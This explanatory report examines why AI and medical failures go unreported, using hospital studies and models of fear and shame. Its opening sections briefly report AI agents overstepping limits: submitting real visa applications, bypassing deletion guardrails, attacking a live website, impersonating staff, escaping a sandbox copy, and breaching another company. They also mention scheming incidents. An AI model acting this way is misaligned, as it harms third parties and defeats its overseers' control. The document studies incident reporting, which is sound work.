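# Why people who cause AI deployment failures underreport them, and what changes that

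## What reporting an AI failure involves, and how underreporting is measured

Underreporting is the gap between the failures that happen and those that anyone records or reveals. Medicine has studied it for decades, because a hospital cannot prevent repeats of mistakes it does not know about, but the study of underreporting in artificial intelligence has barely begun. The first person to know that an AI system has failed is often someone who built, ran or tested it, and that person must decide whether to tell anyone. An *incident* is an event in which an AI system's behaviour caused harm or broke the limits set for it. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

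### Who knows, and whom they can tell

Engineers who build and train AI systems find many failures in their own tests. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a case at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A model under test was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US visa application. When the copy failed to load, the model went to the State Department's public website and submitted the real form instead. It submitted 20 unfinished applications this way in May and August 2026, and the department processed none of them. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and made it public in October.

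An operator is someone who runs or supervises an AI system that somebody else built, such as a programmer who uses a commercial coding agent on a project. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes coding agents that bypassed guardrails against deleting files and destroyed important ones. Operators often report such failures by posting a screenshot. News of one failure by an agent from the coding platform Replit first appeared on X (formerly Twitter), and the attention forced Replit to update its product.

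A red-teamer tries to make an AI system fail in order to find its faults, and may work inside or outside the developer. In October 2026 the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The technology adviser Neely (2026) recounts in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that the agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, for test answers that did not exist. They attempted a database attack and impersonated Epoch staff by name and job title. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they twice worked out that it was a copy and went back to the real one. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that no private data leaked.

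Each of these people can tell three audiences about a failure. An *internal report* goes to the person's own organisation. An *external report* goes to a regulator or an independent reporting body. *Disclosure* means telling the people harmed, or the public. A person can do one of these without the others, so an operator who only posts a screenshot publicly has disclosed a failure without making an internal or external report.

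Hospital figures show large gaps between recording harm internally, reporting it externally and telling patients. The Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) audits the department's programmes, including Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) covers 94 cases of harm that hospitals had already recorded in their own systems. State rules or those of CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, required an external report for 15 of the 94, and hospitals made five of those reports. Some of the missing reports were due to confusion about the rules. For example, one hospital did not report an infection because staff believed the patient had arrived with it, although it had developed more than three days after admission. Hospitals told patients about roughly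 one-third of the harm done to them, according to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*.

An engineer at an AI company usually controls only the internal report. The company decides the rest, and Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report. The law requires them to report only some failures. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI notified European Union authorities, but California officials said the event fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026). A failure can therefore stay private even when an engineer is candid about it with a manager.

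### Six filters between a failure and a public record

Most of what outsiders know about AI failures comes from public databases. The two best known are the AI Incident Database and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor from the OECD, an intergovernmental body. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the path into such a database as a funnel with six successive filters.

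Someone or something has to notice a harm before anyone can report it, and software monitors miss many harms. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of the incidents. After the Hugging Face breach, developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had previously "discovered or disclosed", according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026). The "or" is important because no one could have kept quiet about an incident that no one had discovered.

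The second filter is attribution, which requires somebody to recognise the harm as a failure of the AI system. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) explains why this is hard: the system's behaviour depends closely on the data and the setting in which it runs, something can go wrong at many points in its life, and its visible behaviour may reveal little about the cause. An operator may well blame the instructions instead.

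Next, a record has to be made and kept. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the organisation deploying a system cannot always monitor the text users enter, and that AI agents' memory may not retain enough for an investigator to trace what happened. The record must then reach someone who reports it. Mengesha and colleagues call this fourth filter disclosure and reporting.

The last two filters, capture and scope, belong to the database. Capture is whether the database picks up the report. Both large databases draw mainly on news articles, so they favour sudden and dramatic harm to English speakers who complain loudly. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No single victim has the money to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone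 identifying the pattern. Scope is whether the report fits the database's definition of an incident. The AI Incident Database accepts "near harm" events, whereas the OECD requires actual harm for an incident and classifies potential harm separately as a hazard.

The share of incidents that gets through every filter is the product of the filters' pass rates. A filter's pass rate is the share of incidents reaching it that also get through it. The rates below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

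| Filter | Invented pass rate | Left from 1,000 incidents | Who mainly controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 60% | 600 | Monitoring systems, and the person responsible in part |
| Attribution | 70% | 420 | The person responsible in part, and investigators |
| Recording | 80% | 336 | Logging systems, and the person responsible in part |
| Disclosure and reporting | 30% | 101 | The person responsible, and their employer |
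| Capture | 50% | 50 | Journalists and database editors |
| Scope | 80% | 40 | Whoever writes the definition |

About 4% get through all the filters. No single filter has to be severe for the combined loss to be large, since six filters that each let through 80% would together let through only 26%.

The fourth filter depends most directly on the person who caused or witnessed the failure. That person also has some influence over the first three, through how hard they look, whether they blame the model or the user, and whether they keep the log. Even if everyone who held a record reported it, the invented figures would give 134 entries instead of 40, and 866 incidents would still be missing.

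### How medicine counts what nobody reported

Researchers measure underreporting in hospitals by checking incident reports against patient charts, because reports alone can't show how many are missing. Every hospital patient has a chart, whether or not anything went wrong, so the check doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report a mistake. Independent reviewers read a random sample of charts, list the harm they find, and ask the hospital which of those events its staff had reported.

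HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) compared harm found in patient records with what hospitals' incident reporting systems had captured. It sampled 780 of the roughly one million Medicare patients discharged from hospital in October 2008. Nurses and medical coders screened the records for signs of harm, and the study also flagged patients who had returned to hospital within 30 days. Physicians then reviewed the records of the 420 flagged cases and identified 302 harmful events. The auditors described each event to the hospital concerned and asked whether any incident reporting system had captured it. Hospitals answered for 293 events and had captured 40 of them (14%), including two of the 18 that ended in death or permanent disability.

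The hospitals' administrators mostly attributed the missing reports to staff not recognizing events as reportable, rather than to fear. They judged that 62% of all the events probably fell into this category, often because there was no visible error or because the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% were of a type that staff commonly reported but had not reported this time. If staff had reported those as well, the capture rate would have been 38%. Training seems to have affected what staff saw as harm. They reported every patient fall in the sample, and falls are a frequent subject of hospital safety campaigns, but they reported only one of 17 events related to catheters.

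These explanations call for some caution because administrators gave them about two years after the event, and a nurse who had kept quiet out of fear was unlikely to have told an administrator. HHS OIG also acknowledged that hospitals might have lost some reports or withheld them from the auditors, in which case the true capture rate was higher than 14%.

HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, used the same approach for patients discharged in October 2018. It had answers for 266 events. Hospitals had captured 94 of them (35%) and missed 49%, and the status of the remaining 16% was unclear, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The inspector general took this as a sign of improvement.

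The gain is probably a real improvement, but it is weak evidence that staff had become more willing to report. The 2012 study covered incident reporting systems only. The 2025 study also counted "other surveillance systems", and hospitals had most often caught the 94 events by reviewing medical records (54%) or monitoring patients in real time (40%). Much of the gain may therefore come from better detection, even if staff were no more willing to report than before.

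Other measures more closely reflect an individual's choice about whether to report. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*, a list of its studies, includes a September 2025 finding that nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls that caused major injury and hospitalization among their Medicare-enrolled residents. The homes very likely knew about these falls. Surveys ask staff directly about reporting. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From* (Louch, Macrae and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies of England's National Health Service, including a questionnaire answered by 267 staff in five hospitals. A third had never reported an incident, and only 23% felt confident that they knew how the process worked. The weakness of a survey is that people who have never filed a report may have had nothing to report.

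### Why more reports can be good news

Suppose a hospital's incident reports double in a year. Its patients may be suffering twice as much harm, or its staff may have become twice as honest, and the count is the same either way. Ten of the 34 administrators whom HHS OIG interviewed in the 2012 study mentioned this kind of difficulty. The number of reports is a product of three things:

reports = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harm reported

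Exposure is the number of occasions on which harm could have occurred. A hospital knows how many patients it treated, and chart review shows how many harmful events occurred, so an analyst can calculate the share of those events that were reported. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody publishes figures on use or deployment for most kinds of AI harm. Outside reviewers also cannot normally draw a random sample of a company's logs, the closest equivalent to patient charts.

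Their own estimates show how badly a raw count can mislead. They looked at conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and estimated how often the chatbot encouraged these or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold rise. Their estimate of harmful conversations rose much less, from 2.4 million to 4 million, while all conversations of this type rose from about 4 million to 12 million. By these estimates, the harmful share fell from 60% to about a third, even though database entries increased.

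The estimate is shaky because it applies OpenAI's published ChatGPT figures to every chatbot, and the researchers' model gives only a 58.6% probability that use grew while harm per conversation fell. But it does at least separate the quantities that the database count combines.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected more than 183,000 transcripts that people had posted on X and found 698 incidents related to scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that developers or users did not intend. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold between October 2025 and March 2026, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. Growing interest in the subject therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole increase, but growing use of AI agents might, since the comparison does not correct for it. The sample includes only failures that somebody chose to post, so it is a poor guide to how many people stayed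 silent.

### A simple rule for when a person reports

The choice itself is easier to think about with a small model. Suppose that a person has noticed a failure, understands what it is, and considers only the consequences for himself or herself. Reporting brings some benefit B, such as credit for honesty or help with the repair, and an expected cost R, such as lost time, a damaged career or punishment. Silence costs nothing unless the failure comes out anyway. The chance of that is d, and S is the extra penalty for having hidden it. Reporting is then worth B − R and silence is worth −d × S, so the person reports when

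B + d × S > R

With the invented values B = 2, d = 0.1, S = 40 and R = 10, B + dS is 2 + 4 = 6. This is less than 10, so the person doesn't report. If reporting becomes less burdensome and R falls to 5, the person reports, because 6 exceeds 5. The person also reports if R stays at 10 but the chance of discovery, d, rises to 0.25, because B + dS is then 2 + 10 = 12. Harsher penalties for concealment have less effect when discovery is unlikely. With d at 0.1, S would have to more than double, to above 80, before the person reported.

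In these terms, the view that people stay silent because they fear punishment is a claim that R is large. Neely emphasises d instead. Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI published their accounts of the October tests on the same day, although no regulator required either to do so, and Trajectory's included an oversight gap that opened when a manager went on medical leave. Neely attributes this openness to each organisation's certainty that the other would publish, that is, to a d close to 1. That is plausible, but he also concedes that both had reputational reasons to be open, which would make B large as well, so this episode alone cannot show whether d or B explains the openness.

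The rule leaves out shame, which can stop a person from reporting even when the sum clearly favours it. It also leaves out habit. Hospital administrators in the 2012 study attributed 8% of all events to harm so frequent that staff no longer thought of reporting it. Nor does the rule cover people who did not notice that anything reportable had happened, because they never faced a choice. If the administrators were right, this failure to notice was the larger part of the problem in hospitals, and the rule applies at most to the 25% of events that staff would normally have reported. For those events, the administrators suspected that staff lacked time, which belongs in R, and believed a colleague would file the report, which lowers B.

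## The view that people stay silent because they fear punishment

Many patient-safety researchers attribute missing reports to fear of punishment. The person who knows most about a mistake is often the one who made it, who also has the most to lose if it comes out. A nurse who gives the wrong dose may face blame from colleagues, a disciplinary hearing, dismissal or a lawsuit. Aviation-safety researchers make the same argument about pilots, who can risk their licences by admitting a mistake that nobody else noticed. On this view, silence is a reasonable response to how institutions treat people who admit mistakes, and lecturing them about duty will do little unless that treatment changes.

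### How a rare punishment can keep people quiet

In the rule for when a person reports, punishment is part of R, the expected loss from reporting. That part equals the chance of punishment multiplied by its severity, so even a rare punishment can deter people if it is severe. Suppose a nurse thinks a report carries a 2% chance of dismissal, and dismissal counts as a loss of 500 on the invented scale used earlier. R is then 0.02 × 500 = 10, which is more than the benefits of reporting in that example, 6, so the nurse stays silent. If the nurse puts the chance at 1%, R falls to 5 and the nurse reports.

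Nurses decide whether to report an error based on how likely they think punishment is, which may differ from the actual risk. Smit and Peddle (2025), in *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, reviewed 16 papers covering 3,782 hospital nurses, none of them in the United States. Nurses feared discipline, demotion, financial penalties, dismissal and legal action, and some worried about who else would read the report. The share who reported blame from colleagues varied between studies. In one study, 53% of nurses said that coworkers blamed them when an error occurred. In another, 25% said that colleagues blamed those who made errors, and 22% said that colleagues humiliated them. Where nurses overestimate the risk, a hospital may have to correct that belief as well as change its rules.

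### What hospital staff say stops them

*Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting* (Archer, Hull and colleagues, 2017) contains the largest count of reasons for silence. It covers 110 articles published between 1980 and May 2014, with more than 29,726 participants, and counts 748 mentions of barriers to reporting. Fear of adverse consequences was the most common barrier, with 161 mentions (22%), followed by the reporting process itself with 110 and features of the incident, such as how much harm it did, with 92.

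| What staff feared | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Adverse consequences in general | 51 |
| Litigation | 30 |
| Blame | 24 |
| Judgement by others | 22 |
| Damage to relationships with colleagues, patients or the public | 12 |
| Damage to their career | 10 |
| Other | 12 |

Punishment in the ordinary sense makes up less of this category than the total suggests. Litigation, blame and career damage together come to 64 mentions, or about 9% of all barriers. Another 51 mentions are of unspecified consequences. Fear of judgement is at least as close to shame as to punishment, and the reviewers defined the category to include unpleasant emotions such as guilt. However, they counted 22 complaints about a lack of anonymity or confidentiality under the reporting process instead, although people who want anonymity are often afraid of something.

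*Common Barriers to Reporting Medical Errors* (Aljabari and Kadhim, 2021) counted how many studies found each barrier, not how often each was mentioned. Of the 30 studies reviewed, 19 (63%) found fear of consequences to be a significant barrier, and fear of blame was by far the most common form. Lack of feedback and work climate came next, with eight studies each. In the paper's list of studies, fear was a leading barrier in three of the eight American studies and in 16 of the 22 from elsewhere. The most common barrier in the American studies was work climate. Eight studies is a small sample, and two of them may well have surveyed the same 5,339 pharmacists. Even so, the 63% is a poor guide to workplaces in the United States, where several of the leading AI companies are based.

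Neither review measures how much less people report when they are afraid. Yalew and Yitayew (2021) tried to measure this in *Clinical incident reporting behaviors and associated factors among health professionals*, a survey at a hospital in Dessie, Ethiopia. In March 2020, they gave questionnaires to a random sample of staff and received 291 back. They counted someone as a high reporter only if that person answered "always" to each of three questions about reporting errors, and 36 people (12.4%) did.

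Of the 96 people who feared a legal penalty, eight were high reporters and 88 were not, which gives odds of 0.09. Of the 195 who did not fear one, 28 were high reporters and 167 were not, which gives odds of 0.17. The odds ratio is about 0.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 1.24. Because that interval includes 1, the raw figures are compatible with no difference. After adjusting for age, training and other answers, the researchers estimated an odds ratio of 0.3, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.82. By that estimate, the odds of always reporting were about a third as high for people who feared a legal penalty as for those who did not.

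The adjusted figure is usually the one quoted, but it rests on few cases. The model estimated eight coefficients from 36 high reporters, which is fewer than five per coefficient, and a common rule of thumb is about ten. Fear of blame had an association in the same direction as fear of legal penalties, but it was not statistically significant. The setting was also unusual. 90% of respondents said that the hospital had no reporting guideline and 94% that it had no reporting form, so "reporting" largely meant telling a colleague or someone in charge. Ethiopian criminal law punishes negligent injury to a patient, so the fear of legal penalties was at least realistic.

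### Whether fear causes the silence

Fear may be an important barrier to reporting, but its 22% share of the mentions doesn't show that it accounts for 22% of the missing reports. Archer and colleagues counted a barrier again each time the same article mentioned it. They did not weight studies by quality or size, so a mention from a study of eight people counted as much as one from a study of 2,185. They also recorded 118 "negative cases", in which a study looked at a possible influence on reporting and found that it made no difference.

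A deeper weakness is that nearly all the evidence comes from people explaining their own behaviour. Of the 110 articles, 72 relied on questionnaires alone, and every study that Aljabari and Kadhim reviewed used questionnaires or interviews. "I was afraid of being blamed" is a more comfortable answer than "I couldn't be bothered", because it makes management responsible. Smit and Peddle warn that the surveys in their review probably overstate good attitudes and behaviour. In one, 84% of nurses said they would not hide an error out of self-interest. In another, 89 of the 123 nurses who had experienced an adverse event had not reported it. These were different nurses in different hospitals, so the surveys can't show that any individual nurse said one thing and did another, but they do suggest that what nurses say about reporting is an unreliable guide to what they do.

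Surveys could also understate fear. A nurse who is afraid of her managers may not say so on a form her hospital hands out, even if the hospital promises anonymity.

Evidence that does not rely on staff's own explanations suggests other causes. In the inspector general's 2012 study, administrators mostly attributed missing reports to staff not recognising harm as reportable. Surveys about fear largely miss these cases because their questions are about mistakes that respondents knew about.

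Nurses often describe being more ready to report serious errors than near misses. In one study in Smit and Peddle's review, 52% thought a medication error had to be serious to need reporting, and nurses in other studies regarded near misses as a routine part of the job. If fear of punishment were the main reason for silence, staff would readily report near misses, which hurt nobody and rarely end in court, and hide the most harmful errors. This counts against fear as a complete explanation, but fear may still play a part, because serious harm is also harder to hide. In the rule, a grave error raises the expected penalty for reporting, but it also raises d, the chance that others will find out anyway, and S, the extra penalty for having concealed it. The increases in d and S may outweigh the increase in the penalty for reporting.

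Defenders of the fear explanation have a fair reply to much of this. Fear ranks first in both reviews, although they used different methods and covered different but overlapping periods, and Aljabari and Kadhim found no sign that it had faded over the years. Some of the competing explanations may describe fear in other terms. A "work climate" that discourages reporting is often one in which managers blame individuals, and one study in Aljabari and Kadhim's review found that reporting rates fell where administrators responded to errors by focusing on the person instead of the system. A nurse who expects trouble also has a reason to decide that a bad outcome was a known side effect, and the administrator who later reviews the case will see an honest failure to recognise an error.

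The reply makes it likely that fear suppresses some reports and that surveys which list fear separately miss part of its effect, but it doesn't show how many more reports people would file if the fear went away. Even the Ethiopian survey, the most quantitative of these studies, measured fear and reporting at the same time. Its result could mean that fear stops people from reporting, or that people who already avoid reporting give fear as the reason. Only a comparison of reporting before and after a change in the risk of punishment could separate these explanations.

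### The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

The best-known recent case of AI staff losing their jobs in a dispute about safety information is at OpenAI, which dismissed three researchers in autumn 2026. The dispute concerned what employees may say to outsiders, and OpenAI did not accuse any of the three of causing an AI failure. The case is relevant to how safe other employees feel about speaking, but it can't show what happens to an engineer who admits to having caused an incident.

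OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face that summer, and OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another outside safety group, had six days of access, and that METR published a detailed report in late August. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR. Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation, and was trying to arrange commitments between companies to keep AI models monitorable. The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

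News of the dismissals broke on 1 October. OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company later described a pattern of misconduct with several violations, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), a second-hand account that draws on TechCrunch and CNBC, quotes an internal memo in which a research leader denied any retaliation: "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." It also says that OpenAI did not directly answer TechCrunch's question about which policies the three had violated.

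In an open letter on 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press and say they do not believe they dealt with outside parties beyond the mandates of their jobs. They write that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during it. Korbak said the reason OpenAI gave him, verbally and not in writing, was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. His account is reported in Koch (2026), *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece whose three authors include advocates for AI whistleblowers.

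Wang's case comes closest to the situation that patient-safety researchers worry about. She said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. She said she then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. If that is the whole story, she lost her job over a mistake she reported herself. But OpenAI alleges a wider pattern that it has not described in public, and outsiders can't tell whether the email was the real reason or one of several.

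In a letter at the end of October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the three researchers had shared and with whom, and whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. It matters legally whom the three spoke to because, according to the lawyer Charlie Bullock, existing law does not protect disclosures to private outside groups. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). People hiding a leak would use disappearing messages, but so would people who routinely discuss security matters and want to leave no copies.

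The researchers' main warning is that the dismissals, and what the company said about them, have made former colleagues who still work at OpenAI "afraid to speak", and that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is." This uncertainty could spread fear even if the three did commit serious misconduct. Employees who follow the rules would have no new reason to worry if they knew what the misconduct was. Without an explanation, they have to allow for the possibility that the offence was ordinary contact with an outside evaluator, which makes such contact seem riskier. Companies often have legal and privacy reasons for saying little about a dismissal, so this kind of fear is hard to avoid altogether. Clear written rules about what staff may share with evaluators would reduce it, and the letter asks for them.

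So far, the only evidence that the dismissals silenced anyone comes from three people who had just lost their jobs. They knew their colleagues well but also had an interest in the claim. Other facts suggest that OpenAI staff had been willing to speak until then. According to the members' letter, two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. By 8 October, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Neither fact shows how people behaved after the dismissals, which is what the warning is about.

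The dismissals probably deter external reports more than reports to an employee's own manager, because the dispute centres on contact with outsiders. Fewer external reports would still be a considerable loss. OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki, and the incident became public only when independent researchers revealed it, as Nolan notes. An employee who had told the public sooner would probably have had to disclose confidential information, which is the same general kind of offence that OpenAI alleges against the three.

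### Confidentiality agreements and account bans

Employees feared speaking to outsiders before these dismissals. In June 2024 more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They said that broad confidentiality agreements blocked them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They asked companies not to retaliate against people who share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

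Red-teamers outside the company have no job there to lose, but they depend on it in other ways. Many test a model through an ordinary customer account, whose terms of service forbid trying to get around the model's safeguards, even though that is a large part of red-teaming. The company can close the account, which ends the research, or take legal action over the breach. Testers the company invites may also have signed a confidentiality agreement, and they can lose access to future models if they displease it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) says that some researchers feared account suspensions or legal reprisals for doing such research or releasing the results.

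To describe a flaw, these researchers have to describe how they found it, and that description may be an admission that they broke the terms. A nurse's report can also be an admission, but the nurse didn't set out to cause the error. Fear can therefore take effect earlier in red-teaming than in a hospital. A tester who expects a ban may never run the test, and so have no failure to report. That loss occurs at detection, the first of the six filters, so no count of withheld reports would include it.

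Few studies have measured these fears directly among AI workers, so it is uncertain how common they are. Most of the evidence here comes from open letters and personal accounts. People who sign public letters are self-selected and probably braver than the colleagues on whose behalf they write. A hospital-style questionnaire would have the weaknesses already described, but it would at least reach people who have said nothing in public. It would need separate questions about reporting to a manager, talking to an outside evaluator and going to the press, because an engineer may feel safe doing the first but not the others.

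## The view that shame and damaged self-image keep people silent

A doctor who is certain that nobody will punish an error may still keep quiet about it, because admitting a failure can damage a person's belief in their own competence and their standing with colleagues. People who find that painful may play the failure down, explain it away or avoid the subject. Benjamin and Gallagher (2026), in *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency*, describe this as human nature: after something goes wrong, "we minimize, rationalize, and hope" that it will blow over. If they are right, a hospital or an AI company could abolish every penalty for honest mistakes and still not hear about many of them.

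### Shame and guilt

*When style meets strategy* summarises the usual distinction in psychology, in which guilt is the thought "I did something bad" and shame is the thought "I am a bad person". On this account, guilt encourages confession because a person can make up for a bad act by admitting it and repairing the damage, whereas shame discourages confession because a bad self seems to be something to hide. *Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt* instead defines shame as a feeling of lacking the power to live up to one's ideal self. That definition suits professional errors better, because a nurse or programmer who makes a slip rarely meant any harm but may well feel incompetent.

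The largest review of the evidence, *When is shame linked to constructive approach orientation?* (Leach and Cidam, 2015), suggests that the standard account is too simple. It combined 90 samples, with 12,364 people in total, to test whether shame was linked to constructive responses to failure, such as helping others or trying to improve. Shame was linked to more constructive responses when people could repair the failure (an effect size of 0.47, or roughly half a standard deviation), but to less constructive responses when repair was harder (−0.34).

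| Emotion | Link to constructive responses when repair was easier | Link when repair was harder |
|---|---|---|
| Shame | 0.44 | −0.08 |
| Guilt | 0.43 | 0.27 |

By these figures, an engineer who can reverse a faulty update may report it partly out of shame, while one whose coding agent has destroyed a customer's only copy of some data may say nothing. But the review measured constructive behaviour in general, not error reports. Its pattern also fits poorly with what nurses report about themselves. They say they are more willing to report serious errors than near misses, even though serious harm is usually harder to repair.

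Both emotions can go into the rule for when a person reports. Let H be the shame of telling someone and G the guilt of keeping quiet. The person then reports when

B + d × S + G > R + H

In the earlier example, B + dS was 6. Suppose an employer has removed all penalties, so R is only 2, which covers the time the report takes. Without shame or guilt, the person reports. If H is 5, the right-hand side rises to 7 and the person stays silent. If keeping the secret also brings guilt of 3, the left-hand side rises to 9 and the person reports.

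Clinicians in Israel described shame and damaged self-image at 15 workshops on telling patients about errors, which the health ministry ran between 2018 and 2020. Finkelstein, Brezis and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure following a medical error*, recorded the discussions, which 997 people attended. One participant said that colleagues remember a person for the mistake and not for decades of good work, "so, I think people refrain from saying anything". Another cared less about a lawsuit than about "my own healing in admitting my mistake". The participants were volunteers, 85% of them had management duties, and they spoke in front of hospital executives and a patient or relative who had experienced an error elsewhere. They probably favored openness more than most of their colleagues did, or at least wanted to appear to.

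### Self-justification and hindsight

Guilt encourages people to report only while they believe they did something wrong. Self-justification changes that belief, which makes the act easier to live with. In *Changes in interpersonal perception as a means of reducing cognitive dissonance* (1960), Keith Davis and Edward Jones had students read a harsh assessment to another student. Only some were given a choice about doing it, and only some expected to meet the other student afterwards and explain that the assessment was not their real opinion. Those who had chosen to read it and had no chance to take it back came to like the other student less, apparently because disliking the person they had hurt made the act easier to justify.

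Davis and Jones drew on the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel discomfort when their actions clash with their view of themselves and change their beliefs to reduce it. David Vaidis and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested the theory by having students in 39 laboratories write essays against their own opinions. Writing the essay shifted their attitudes, but having a choice about it made no clear difference, contrary to the theory. The laboratory evidence for self-justification is therefore weaker than textbooks used to suggest, though it may still be common after real harm, since writing an essay is very different from harming a patient.

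Hindsight, by contrast, can make people feel more at fault than they were. Fischhoff (1975, reprinted 2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, gave people a passage about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Similarly, an engineer who rereads the logs after an incident may find the warning signs obvious and wonder how anyone competent could have missed them, and colleagues who read the same logs may react the same way.

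The effect is modest, however. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) pooled 122 studies in *The hindsight bias* and found an average correlation of 0.17, which corresponds to about 3% of the variation in people's judgements. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work. Two failed and one, with 890 participants, succeeded. Hindsight probably adds to shame after an error, but it is unlikely to be a main cause of silence.

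### The second victim

The best-known description of shame after a medical error is *Medical error* (Wu, 2000), a short essay by the physician Albert Wu. He recalled that when he was a junior hospital doctor, another trainee missed the signs of a dangerous heart condition on a patient's electrocardiogram, and the patient had to go to the operating room late that night. News spread quickly, and the other trainees judged their colleague incompetent. Wu privately wondered whether he could have made the same mistake. He called the doctor in such a case the *second victim*, the patient being the first.

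Wu wrote that a doctor who has made a bad mistake feels exposed and is "seized by the instinct to see if anyone has noticed". The doctor knows that confessing is right but dreads punishment and the patient's anger, so Wu's account includes both shame and fear of punishment. He attributed much of the distress to an expectation of perfection, which leads hospitals to treat each error as an anomaly and look for someone to blame. Doctors without support often became angry and blamed the patient or other staff, which looks much like self-justification. Wu relied on his own experience and observation and offered no data on how many doctors kept quiet.

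Scott, Hirschinger and colleagues (2009), in *The natural history of recovery for the healthcare provider “second victim”*, tried to describe the experience more systematically. They interviewed 31 staff of the University of Missouri's health system, about a third of them physicians, and identified six stages:

1. The person realises what has happened while still trying to care for the patient.
2. The person replays the event and asks what they could have done differently. One recalled that "everything was clearer looking at things in retrospect".
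3. The person looks for someone to confide in and worries about what colleagues think.
4. The person faces the institution's investigation and worries about their job, licence and possible lawsuits.
5. The person seeks emotional support.
6. The person moves on, which for some means leaving the job.

Twenty of the 31 said they had lost confidence, and 12 feared for their reputation. One spent months assuming that everyone on the unit knew, and wondered whether colleagues saw "this loser who doesn't know what is going on". In this sequence, worry about colleagues' opinions comes before worry about formal consequences, which suggests that shame is not just fear of punishment. But the order is based on memories up to 44 months old, and the first three stages could overlap. The researchers also found participants through the hospital's investigations of safety events, so the sample left out people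 who had successfully hidden a mistake.

Estimates of how common this distress is vary widely. In a Missouri survey, 175 of 1,160 staff (15%) said a safety event in the past year had caused them personal problems such as anxiety. *An Evidence and Consensus-Based Definition of Second Victim* (Vanhaecht, Seys and colleagues, 2022) cites figures from 9% to 38.7% over six months and up to 86.3% over five years. *Second victim* (da Silva, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that put the share over a whole career at 58% and found that 60% of those affected recovered within a month, while 20% took more than a year or never recovered.

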